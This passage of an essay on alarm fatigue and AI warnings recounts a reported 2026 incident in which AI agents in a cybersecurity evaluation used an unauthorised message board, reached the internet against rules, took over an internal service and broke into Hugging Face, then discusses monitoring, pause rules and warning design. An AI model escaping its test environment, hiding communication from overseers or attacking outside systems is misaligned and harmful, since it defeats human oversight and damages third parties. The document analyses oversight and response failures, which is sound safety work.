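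The same could happen at an AI company. If managers halt a training run and the danger turns out not to be real, the colleague who opposed the halt will have more influence the next time, even if that colleague was right only by luck.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

OpenAI's conduct before the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of people inside an AI company responding to early warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

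| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know the message board existed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
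| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew of; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to their own agents | They stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |

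Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. The main break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not know about it until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The response failed at a different point each time. In late May somebody noticed, but the information did not reach the people who would later need it. On 27 June the responders understood much of the activity, including that agents were using the message board to move through the network. They believed the alert was real but judged that it did not require them to stop the run. On 5 July people with authority acted within hours, but they thought they were dealing with a compromised server. By then two groups of colleagues had found the message board, but the leaders in charge still did not know that it existed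 or what it meant.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, so it calls for some caution. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also investigated, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review does not cover the alerts in May and June or the decision on 5 July. OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of those signals when it published its account.

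### Was it alarm fatigue?

Neither OpenAI's account nor Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, attributes the missed warnings to alarm fatigue. Showing that it was the cause would require data on how many alerts the on-call staff received, what share needed action, and whether staff responded more slowly or less often as alerts accumulated. OpenAI has not published any of this. The decision on 27 June is consistent with alarm fatigue, but people who had never seen an alert before could also have made it.

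The alert was hard to judge because the evaluation asked agents to break into software, and staff expected to see some behaviour that looked like hacking. That could lead to the kind of normalisation Vaughan described, in which people accept each odd event because it resembles earlier ones that did no harm. But this is only a guess about what the responders were thinking.

There is better evidence that the leaders lacked information. OpenAI says so directly, and also admits that weaknesses in how it responded to and passed on early warning signs contributed to the incident. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post, published the same day, is slightly more critical and says they "should" have.

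Unclear ownership probably also played a part. In its plan of action, OpenAI promises to specify which teams must join the response when a model misbehaves, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. A company has little need to clarify these rights if everybody already knows them. This evidence is indirect, because a company might tighten its rules after an embarrassing incident even if the rules were not the problem.

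Schedule pressure may also affect how people respond to a warning. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had left the test environment. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The quick restart on 7 July fits that description, but people who sincerely thought they had fixed the problem would also have restarted. OpenAI has not had a chance to answer the allegations in court. A spokesperson objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face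 hack*.

OpenAI also had a system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation. An alert is also useful only if the person who receives it acts on it, and someone did receive the one on 27 June.

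The explanation with the most support is that the leaders had incomplete information, followed by unclear ownership. Schedule pressure is plausible but disputed. Alarm fatigue is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it. If this ranking is right, sending fewer alerts in June would have helped little, and the staff instead needed a rule for what to do with the one they had.

### Making "stop" the default

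OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, they page staff at any hour. OpenAI aims to send this notification within 30 minutes of detecting the suspicious activity. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop a run. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days.

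It is unclear whether the June alert would have counted as severe enough. The rule could also create the fatigue that nobody has yet shown to exist. If only one severe alert in 57 were real, as with the hypothetical detector described earlier, staff would have to pause or clear 56 runs for every real emergency. People who clear alerts all week under a half-hour deadline may get into the habit of finding reasons to call them false. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, but this would not prevent someone from answering and clearing a real alert too hastily.

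On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training got limited access to the internet despite the company's controls. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites a statement the company published in November. By then OpenAI had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

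In late May, no one had stopped the run after a similar sign of forbidden internet access. If repeated incidents were dulling the response inside OpenAI, the reaction in September should have been weaker than in May, but it was far stronger. This is only one company, and it was under intense public scrutiny by September. Still, it shows that people who have dismissed one warning can take the next more seriously, at least after ignoring the first has had bad consequences.

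OpenAI had already announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. The pause applied to the latest models meant for release and covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August, and the company described the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

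Anthropic's delay in the autumn is more surprising, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that Amodei would extend the delay if progress was insufficient by January. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Six weeks is short, but the delay was still an expensive response to a general warning for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

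The July letter from AI company employees is also evidence against the idea that insiders have stopped believing the warnings. Most of its signatories presumably could not respond by slowing down their own companies, because they lacked the authority.

### Pledges, lawsuits and the lack of a binding limit

Governments responded after July, but mostly without requiring anyone to act. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

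Trump refused to go further. In mid-September, according to Axios, he rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one it needed was a strong, smart president. The Associated Press reported later that month that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, even as leading executives were urging caution. He had heard the warnings, some from the people who signed the accord with him. It is hard to know what he believes about the danger, but he publicly held that slowing down would be a mistake, so his refusal looks more like a policy disagreement than fatigue.

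Sam Altman's promise on evaluator access shows how a strong voluntary commitment can shrink. On 12 September he pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord.

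In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask the evaluators to remove confidential information from their reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If a worried engineer told them about something like the message board, they could not publish it on the engineer's word alone, but they could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

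State officials have used stronger powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Sabin. California's suit seeks an injunction and civil penalties, so it could end in a binding order. But Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and a contested case can take years. A lawsuit can change how a company prepares for the next warning, but it is too slow to stop a training run that becomes dangerous overnight.

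Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that people can believe a warning and still respond badly. Their main example is COVID-19. They think even a small chance that the virus had leaked from a laboratory should have led countries to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted, although they note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They also give an example of politicians using a shock to pursue an existing goal. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who had long wanted to overthrow Iraq's government got their war, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. They conclude that a warning shot will lead to a halt in AI development only if people in government have prepared for one beforehand.

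They also predicted that developers might respond to an AI disaster by calling for more AI. OpenAI's response partly fits this prediction. In its technical report, it recommends "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes" against attacks like the one its own agents carried out. The recommendation may well be sensible, because human defenders struggle to keep up with hundreds of agents. OpenAI also slowed its own training, which was not part of the prediction.

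By the end of November, the heads of both companies were asking for limits. Amodei argued that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run as well as before a release, and letting a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous. A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. In early December these were still proposals.

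For now, if a critical warning left only hours to act, the response would depend almost entirely on the developer's own staff. They would see the warning first and could stop a model within a minute, but they work for the company that would lose the most money by stopping it. They would have no authority over a competitor's model, and the federal official with the most power to intervene has said that he does not want to slow AI down.

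## Deciding when a warning is worth issuing

People who see signs of danger usually have to decide whether to warn others before they know if the danger is real. A false alarm wastes the time or money of everyone who responds, though people may lose far more if the danger is real and nobody warns them. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for comparing these losses, but it ignores how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning.

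### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of responding, L the loss that a response would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Responding costs C whether or not the event happens. Doing nothing costs L if it does happen, or pL on average. A response is therefore worth its cost when pL is greater than C, which means a warner should speak up when

p > C / L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses Aesop's fable to compare the cost of responding to a warning with the loss it could prevent. In the fable, villagers run to help a shepherd boy two or three times, find no wolf, and stay at home when a real one comes. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a response costs $60. If the wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should then call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of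 his alarms may be false. The villagers in the fable stopped responding when about 67% of the alarms were false.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, uses the same reasoning to defend people who warn about AI. If a wolf attack does 100 times as much harm as responding to an alarm, she argues, up to 99 false alarms per wolf are worth it. At exactly 99 the village breaks even, because it responds 100 times to prevent one attack. People have asked Grace whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about earlier GPT models. She doesn't know of any who did, but she thinks that hurrying to deny it wrongly implies that even one unneeded warning would be shameful.

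How probable a harm must be to justify a warning depends on the cost of the recommended action. Suppose an AI system might cause $1 billion of damage, and that either pausing a test or delaying the whole model would prevent it. A pause that costs $100,000 is worthwhile if the probability of the damage is above 0.01%, while a delay that costs $500 million is worthwhile only if it is above 50%. Whoever issues the warning therefore needs to choose the action before judging whether the evidence is strong enough. If the audience can do nothing to prevent the harm, no probability is high enough, unless public worry leads someone with more power to act.

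Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object that estimates of p for advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. But people must still decide whether to warn. Under this rule, staying silent makes sense only if p is below C/L, so people who refuse both to estimate p and to warn are acting as if it were. They don't need a precise figure, only a view on whether p is above or below that threshold. If C is small relative to L, 2% and 20% may both be high enough to justify a warning, but if C is larger, the two estimates could lead to opposite decisions, and in that case the objection is serious.

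### When the audience has a different ratio

Grace treats the village as one person, but the shepherd and his neighbours may have different amounts at stake. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real. For the shepherd, a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as having to answer an alarm, so answering 20 alarms takes 20 units of effort and prevents a loss of 100. His neighbours do the running and own few of the sheep, so for them an attack is only ten times as bad, and the same 20 units of effort prevent a loss of 10. They will rationally stop coming, although the shepherd is still right to call by his own ratio.

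He could get the villagers to respond again by calling only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%. He could also have one villager go to look while the other five kept working. Each alarm would then interrupt a sixth as much work, and a 5% chance of a wolf would justify it, as long as the villager who went could fetch help in time.

AI developers are in the neighbours' position. A company that halts a training run pays for the halt, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the total damage would be 100 times the cost of the halt and a tenth of it would fall on the company, the company would lose only 10 times that cost. At a 5% risk, the halt is worthwhile for society but not for the company. Its managers might therefore believe a warning and still reject it, even without alarm fatigue. Making companies pay for the damage they cause to others would bring their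 losses closer to the total, though no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

### What a false alarm costs in trust

Even when everyone has the same ratio, the simple rule doesn't account for how a false alarm affects responses to later warnings. Suppose 90% of people respond to the first warning and each false alarm reduces this share by 3% of its current value. Then 87.3% respond after one false alarm, and about 49% respond after 20.

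Suppose a full response uses 1 unit of resources, an unopposed wolf destroys 100 units, and one more wolf is certain to come later. If the shepherd now raises a 21st false alarm, the 49% who respond waste about 0.5 units. The false alarm also lowers the share who will respond to the later wolf by about 1.5 percentage points, which reduces protection by about 1.5 units, three times the immediate waste.

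If false alarms don't reduce trust, 90% of people still respond after 20 of them. A 21st false alarm then wastes 0.9 units but doesn't reduce the protection from later warnings.

To include trust in the rule, let d be the proportion of the response that one false alarm destroys. The shepherd should call when

pL > C + (1 − p)dL

The last term is the chance that the alarm is false multiplied by the later protection a false alarm would destroy. The table uses the same invented village, with L = 100 and C = 1.

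| Response lost per false alarm (d) | Share responding after 20 false alarms | Later protection destroyed, relative to direct cost | Call if p is above | Break-even false alarms per wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | None | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1% | 74% | Equal | 2.0% | About 50 |
| 3% | 49% | 3 times | 3.9% | About 25 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 times | 10.0% | 9 |

Grace's figure of 99 is therefore correct only if false alarms don't damage trust. With a 3% loss of trust, it drops to about 25, still far more than the villagers in the fable tolerated. Studies of storm warnings suggest that the real loss is small, perhaps zero, but nobody has measured it for AI warnings. The example also leaves out anything that might restore trust, such as a correct warning or a quiet period.

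The answer changes much more if the later danger is worse than the present one. Suppose the later wolf would do 10,000 units of harm and d is 3%. The shepherd should then warn of a 100-unit danger only if he is at least 75% sure of it. This is the best argument for saving one's credibility for a critical warning, but it depends on the worse danger being certain to come. If its chance is only 1%, its average harm is back to 100 units and the threshold returns to 3.9%. The argument also depends on a false alarm about a small danger making people as reluctant to respond to a warning of a large danger as to another warning of a small one.

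### Two models of the best threshold

Roulston and Smith asked how high forecasters should set their probability threshold for issuing a warning if false alarms make people less likely to act. They assumed that compliance equals the threshold raised to a power, λ, which is higher when people are less tolerant of false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone obeys every warning. If λ is 1, half of people obey when the threshold is 50%, and a tenth obey when it is 10%.

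In the simplest case, λ is 1, a response costs almost nothing, and all forecast probabilities from 0% to 100% are equally common. People's protection equals the share of events that get a warning multiplied by the share of people who obey.

| Warn above | Events with a warning | People who obey | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
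| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best probability threshold for issuing a warning is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. The cost-loss rule alone would put it near zero. With a low threshold, nearly every event is preceded by a warning but few people listen, while a high threshold gets people to comply but misses most events.

This case exaggerates the benefit of restraint for rare events, because forecasts of 60% or more are seldom available for them. Roulston and Smith therefore ran a second version in which such forecasts could be rare. Raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cut the average total cost by more than half when high-probability forecasts were common, people were fairly tolerant (λ of about 0.2) and C/L was 1%. When these forecasts were rare and people were intolerant, choosing the best threshold saved less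 than 5%, because intolerant people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever give.

An AI catastrophe is probably a rare event. If so, someone considering a warning would gain little by waiting for stronger evidence, since the evidence may not become strong enough to convince a sceptical audience before it is too late.

The model's weak point is its compliance curve, which Roulston and Smith assumed. They say the real relationship is poorly understood and may depend on what the neighbours do. They advise forecasters to publish probabilities and let each user decide. Anyone who issues a yes-or-no warning has to guess both the audience's cost-loss ratio and its patience. With a published probability, the shepherd and his neighbours could each apply their own ratio.

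In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance is fixed once the forecaster has chosen a threshold. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, let trust rise and fall with each warning. They simulated a thousand years of river floods in a town whose preparedness depended equally on its memory of past floods and its trust in the warning system. Trust ran from 0 to 1, and in the basic version it rose by 0.1 after a correct warning and fell by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. Memory of floods halved every 25 years.

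In one run of the model, a string of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a severe flood in year 452, but the flood did more damage than in a version of the model that left out trust.

Sawada and colleagues cite an estimate that responding to a flood warning costs only about 2% of the damage it can avoid. Under the simple rule, forecasters should therefore warn even when the probability of a flood is very low. But in the simulations, very low warning thresholds increased total damage even when responding cost nothing, because false alarms left people less prepared for later floods. Sawada and colleagues call this an "implicit cost" of false alarms. The 1.5 units in the village example are the same kind of cost.

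The choice of threshold mattered more in towns with high levees than in towns that flooded frequently. Residents of a well-protected town have few floods to remember and few chances to see a warning come true, so they can't easily regain trust after a false alarm. Trust in warnings of AI catastrophe is even harder to rebuild, because no one has seen such a warning come true.

In many of the simulations, though, setting the threshold somewhat too high or too low made little difference to the damage. This may help explain why the tornado surveys disagree. If forecasters everywhere already use roughly the right threshold, comparing regions will show only a weak cry-wolf effect. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their trust equation, so the simulation is better evidence about which factors matter than about what threshold to use.

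### People who keep quiet

These models assume that warners want to minimise the total loss, but real warners also care about their reputations. *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hold back warnings about unlikely disasters because they fear blame if nothing happens.

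In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a very dangerous virus would emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions if it emerged, but they could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous, and assured both groups that decision-makers would take them seriously. The named group was less willing to warn, averaging 4.56 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.25 for the anonymous group, and more concerned about blame, averaging 4.12 compared with 2.90.

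Later studies compared unlikely, severe risks with likely, smaller ones.

| Participants | Unlikely risk | Likely risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | 1% chance of a storm killing 100 million people | 99% chance of one killing 1 million | More willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the risk was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24) |
| 498 elected local policymakers in the US | 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue | 99% chance of losing $1 million | Stronger preference for an anonymous newspaper article when the risk was unlikely |
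| 500 AI researchers | An unlikely but severe AI risk | A likely but moderate AI risk | More worry about criticism when the risk was unlikely (3.56 against 2.96) |

In each of the first two rows, the average harm is almost the same for both risks, so under the cost-loss rule there is almost equal reason to warn of either. But someone who warns of a 1% risk will look wrong 99 times in 100. The researchers also repeated the storm study with 381 people in China, who were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity for both kinds of risk.

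The fear of blame is partly justified. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the danger did not occur, even though the warner could not have known this in advance. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*.

The scenarios were hypothetical and the effects were moderate. Even people who would be named leaned slightly towards warning. The AI researchers reported how much they would worry about criticism, which doesn't tell us how many have kept quiet. Still, people who keep quiet leave no record, so studies like these are among the few ways to detect the problem.

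Fear of blame also makes the balance of harm and benefit different for the person giving a warning than for the public. An engineer who raises a false alarm may lose the respect of colleagues or a chance of promotion, while the benefits of a correct alarm go mostly to strangers. This discourages some warnings that would be worth issuing. The shepherd who cried wolf has the opposite incentive, because his neighbours do the work of responding. Some people may therefore warn too much about AI while others, including some with better evidence, say nothing.

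Staying silent can do more harm than warning, even when false alarms damage trust. In the village that loses 3% of its response with each false alarm, answering a danger that has a 10% chance of being real prevents 10 units of loss on average and causes 3.7, including 2.7 from lost trust. Staying quiet would therefore be a mistake, whether to protect the village's trust or to avoid embarrassment.

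Caviola and colleagues propose systems that publish experts' risk estimates, arguments and qualifications but not their names. An organisation could also regularly ask its experts to list every risk they see, including speculative ones, so that nobody has to volunteer a warning. Study participants were much more likely to warn of an unlikely disaster when others already had. Evan Hubinger's public support for Jacob Coxon the day after his resignation fits this pattern, though Hubinger might have spoken up anyway.

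### Probabilities, dates and public records

Warners can partly protect themselves by saying how likely they think the danger is. In one of the ten studies, when a danger failed to appear, people trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said how likely it was.

Giving people a probability can also persuade them to act. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The loss happened in half of the rounds on average. When protection cost 75 tokens, the best choice without more information was to take the risk. Some players saw the probability of a loss in each round, some saw only advice on what to do, and others saw both.

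Advice alone was better at keeping players to the default, but probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should. Bolton and Katok think this is because plain advice sounds certain, so each failure damages its credibility more. Players who saw both got most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the advice was worked out was no substitute for giving the probability.

A warning about AI usually asks people to depart from the default of carrying on. The experiment therefore supports wording such as "we think there is a 10% chance that this model will escape our controls within a month, and we recommend suspending its internet access". But the players faced probabilities much higher than 1% and learned the result after every round. People may ignore a 1% chance, or drop the number when they repeat the warning, as journalists and critics did when they turned the extinction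 statement into a forecast.

The warning should also give a date, and if that date passes without the event, the warner should explain why. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, advises that people who understand the reason for a single false alarm will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Explanations can also make people more tolerant of repeated false alarms, although she notes that hazards with a high false alarm ratio tend to prompt less action over time.

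Grace proposes solving the wolf problem by collecting detailed records of what each person or movement predicted and scoring those predictions carefully. A common method is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone says 50% and the event happens, the score is (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25.

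Scoring works well for frequent forecasts, such as whether a model will pass a certain test this year or whether an AI agent will break into an outside company. It would reveal who exaggerates and let careful warners earn trust without waiting for a disaster. It would also discourage vague warnings, if listeners gave no credit for claims that can't be scored.

The Brier score works much less well for rare disasters. Imagine a shepherd who says there is a 5% chance of a wolf on 20 occasions, one of which brings a wolf. His Brier score is 0.0475, where lower is better. A neighbour who said 0% every time gets 0.05, which is almost as good. But if each response uses 1 unit of resources and an unanswered wolf destroys 100, a village that responded to all the shepherd's warnings would use 20 units, while one that followed the neighbour would lose 100. A useful scoring system would also have to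 count the losses people would have suffered by following each forecaster.

There may also be too few results to score a warner's forecasts. If a warner gives each of 20 independent dangers a 5% chance, and those probabilities are correct, there is still a 36% chance that none of them happens. The chance of no events falls below 5% only when there are at least 59 such dangers. Hubinger's forecast about human extinction will produce only one result.

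Another difficulty is that when people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning counts as a failed forecast. A warner could give two probabilities of disaster, such as 10% if training continues and 1% if it stops. Only one of them can be tested, but if training stopped and no disaster followed, people would at least not count that as a failure of the 10% forecast.

Anonymity also conflicts with scoring, because an anonymous warner can't build a reputation. A trusted organisation could solve this by keeping each expert's record under a pseudonym. The harder problem is that a good record on smaller questions may not carry over to predicting catastrophe. Someone who forecasts AI test results well knows how AI is progressing, but may still be wrong about whether a more capable system would turn on its makers. Grace is probably right that scoring would be much fairer than ridiculing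 every warning of a danger that fails to appear. Scoring would work for warnings that come often enough to test, but the audience would still have to judge a warning of AI catastrophe by its argument.

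## Setting warning levels so that the gravest one stands out

An organisation that warns often can still make its gravest warning sound different from the rest. It has to decide what deserves an alarm, how many levels to use, who may declare the highest one, what people must do at each level and how to lower the level afterwards. Hospitals have tested some of these choices. The United States got several wrong with its colour-coded terror alerts, which lasted nine years.

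### What deserves an alarm

In early industrial control rooms, every alarm took up space on a panel, so adding one often meant removing another. When computers replaced the panels, adding an alarm took almost no effort, and engineers put alarms on nearly everything. Publishing an AI warning takes just as little effort. Under ISA-18.2, an American standard for process plants, a condition counts as an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator, and other conditions can be recorded in a log.

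Hospitals can move towards this rule by switching alarms off, widening their limits or adding a delay. A 15-second delay prevents an alarm for a ten-second dip in oxygen, but it also makes the alarm for a real emergency sound 15 seconds later. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% could remove up to 30% of low-oxygen alarms, a ten-second delay up to 42%, and both together up to 55%. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* cites a cut of more than 85% from an 88% limit with a 15-second delay.

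Real wards have had mixed results. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a cardiac and transplant intensive-care unit that changed 17 alarm settings and retrained its nurses. Alarms per patient fell by about a third, but roughly nine-tenths of that drop came from alarms the unit had switched off. Oxygen alarms did not fall, even though the monitors now averaged each oxygen reading over ten seconds.

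Boston Medical Center made a much larger cut in alarms. Its cardiac unit had 28 monitored patients and more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014). Staff widened the heart-rate limits and silenced clinically insignificant alarms. They also raised heart-rate alarms from "warning" to "crisis", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*. The hospital wanted to fix the problem that life-threatening rhythms set off only a warning, according to Linson's *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (2014).

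| Unit | Main change | Effect on alarms | Response or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston cardiac unit | Wider limits, minor alarms silenced, heart-rate alarms made top priority | Down 89% | No later incident reports about cardiac alarms |
| Cardiac and transplant intensive care | Ten alarms switched off, other settings changed | From 88 to 59 per patient per day | Nurses' attitudes barely changed |
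| Children's unit | Regular review of settings, monitors removed when no longer needed | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | Better response hoped for |
| Eight children's wards in Philadelphia | Staff discussed the patients with the most alarms | 97 fewer a day per patient discussed, no clear change for whole wards | No emergencies linked to the changes |

The third row comes from AHRQ PSNet's *A team-based approach to reducing cardiac monitor alarms*. Only the Philadelphia hospital randomly assigned wards to make the change or carry on as before. Its staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day, which explains why the wards as a whole got no quieter.

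These projects show that hospitals can remove many alarms, but they provide much less evidence on whether staff then respond better to the alarms that remain. Boston's head of clinical engineering said in PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff "were keenly listening for alarms" afterwards, but this was only an impression. An absence of incident reports is weak evidence too, because such incidents are rare and hospitals often don't report them. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies and found that researchers had rarely measured patient outcomes. In one of the nine, alarms increased after staff adjusted the limits for each patient. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, add that nobody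 knows how long the benefits last. The best evidence of a better response is still the simulator experiment by Shanmugham and colleagues, in which people with fewer alarms made fewer mistakes.

The Boston hospital silenced its minor alarms but kept a record of them, and physicians found the record more useful after the change. An AI developer could similarly put minor incidents in a regular public report, where researchers can look for patterns, and separately announce only those that someone outside the company needs to act on. A company could misuse this system to hide bad news, so it should publish the report on fixed dates and let an outsider check what went into it.

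### How many levels

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a terror scale with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* reports that the government changed the level 17 times between 2002 and 2006 but never lowered it to either of the bottom two. It used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain, so for nearly everyone the level was always yellow or orange.

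The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* argues that constant yellow and orange alerts made the public less sensitive to them. That is plausible, but people may also have ignored the colours because nobody had told them what to do differently on an orange day. Fewer orange alerts would have helped with habituation, but would not have given people a better idea of how to respond.

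In 2009 a government task force split evenly over whether to keep the colours. Its members agreed that five levels were no longer useful and that three would be better, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *HSAC Meeting Minutes* (2009). They also wanted alerts to cover particular regions or industries instead of the whole country.

No strong evidence supports an exact number of levels, but a sensible limit is the number of different actions the audience can take. If people would act the same way at two levels, the distinction only gives them more to remember. The highest level also needs to be rare, and ISA-18.2 suggests giving high priority to only about 5% of a plant's alarms. A distinctive look that the organisation never uses for lesser news would also help, since changing the appearance of security warnings slowed habituation.

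### Who may declare the highest level

The terror scale had weak rules for changing the level. In a passage quoted by Security Debrief, the task force found that no staff were dedicated to running the system in a crisis. It asked for written criteria and a procedure for applying them to new information. Without such rules, it is hard to tell a judgement about danger from a political one. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, wrote in a memoir that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election. He did not raise it, but his account gave people a reason to doubt other changes to the level.

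AI companies face a similar problem because they rate their own models. Managers have a reason to avoid a high rating, since it can delay a product. A high rating can also make the product sound powerful, so cynics have a reason to dismiss it as marketing. Having an outside body confirm the rating would help with both problems.

It makes sense to let any qualified employee raise the highest warning level provisionally, and to require a second person from outside the project to confirm or cancel it within a set time. Requiring outside approval first would be too slow if a model were already attacking other computers. In 1973 a junior Israeli officer reported signs of a possible war, but his superior didn't pass the reports on. A rule like this would have given him another way to raise the alarm, though it would also lead to more false alarms.

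### What each level should trigger

The three Swedish emergency departments studied by Johansson and colleagues had three levels of alarm, each with its own sound. A low-severity alarm stopped by itself if the patient's readings returned to normal, but someone had to go to the bedside to confirm a high-severity one. Staff confirmed the high-severity alarms much faster. They may have judged them more urgent, but the rule probably helped too, because it is hard to put off responding to a sound that will not stop.

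The departments were less clear about who should respond. Almost everyone interviewed said the whole team was responsible. One physician admitted that when the nurse was away, the others might assume someone else would handle an alarm. Each warning level should therefore name a person or role as well as an action. "Level three: the security lead disconnects the model from the internet within ten minutes" leaves much less room to assume that someone else will act than "level three: severe" does.

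Making a warning sound more urgent may not be enough if its meaning is no clearer. In the unit that Sowan and colleagues studied, staff made the most serious alarms louder and the moderate ones quieter. Afterwards, nurses still ranked difficulty in understanding an alarm's priority among their three biggest problems.

### How a level comes down

By April 2011 the terror scale had not changed for nearly five years. It stood at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else. Janet Napolitano, then the homeland security secretary, said it had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics" (The Washington Times, 2011).

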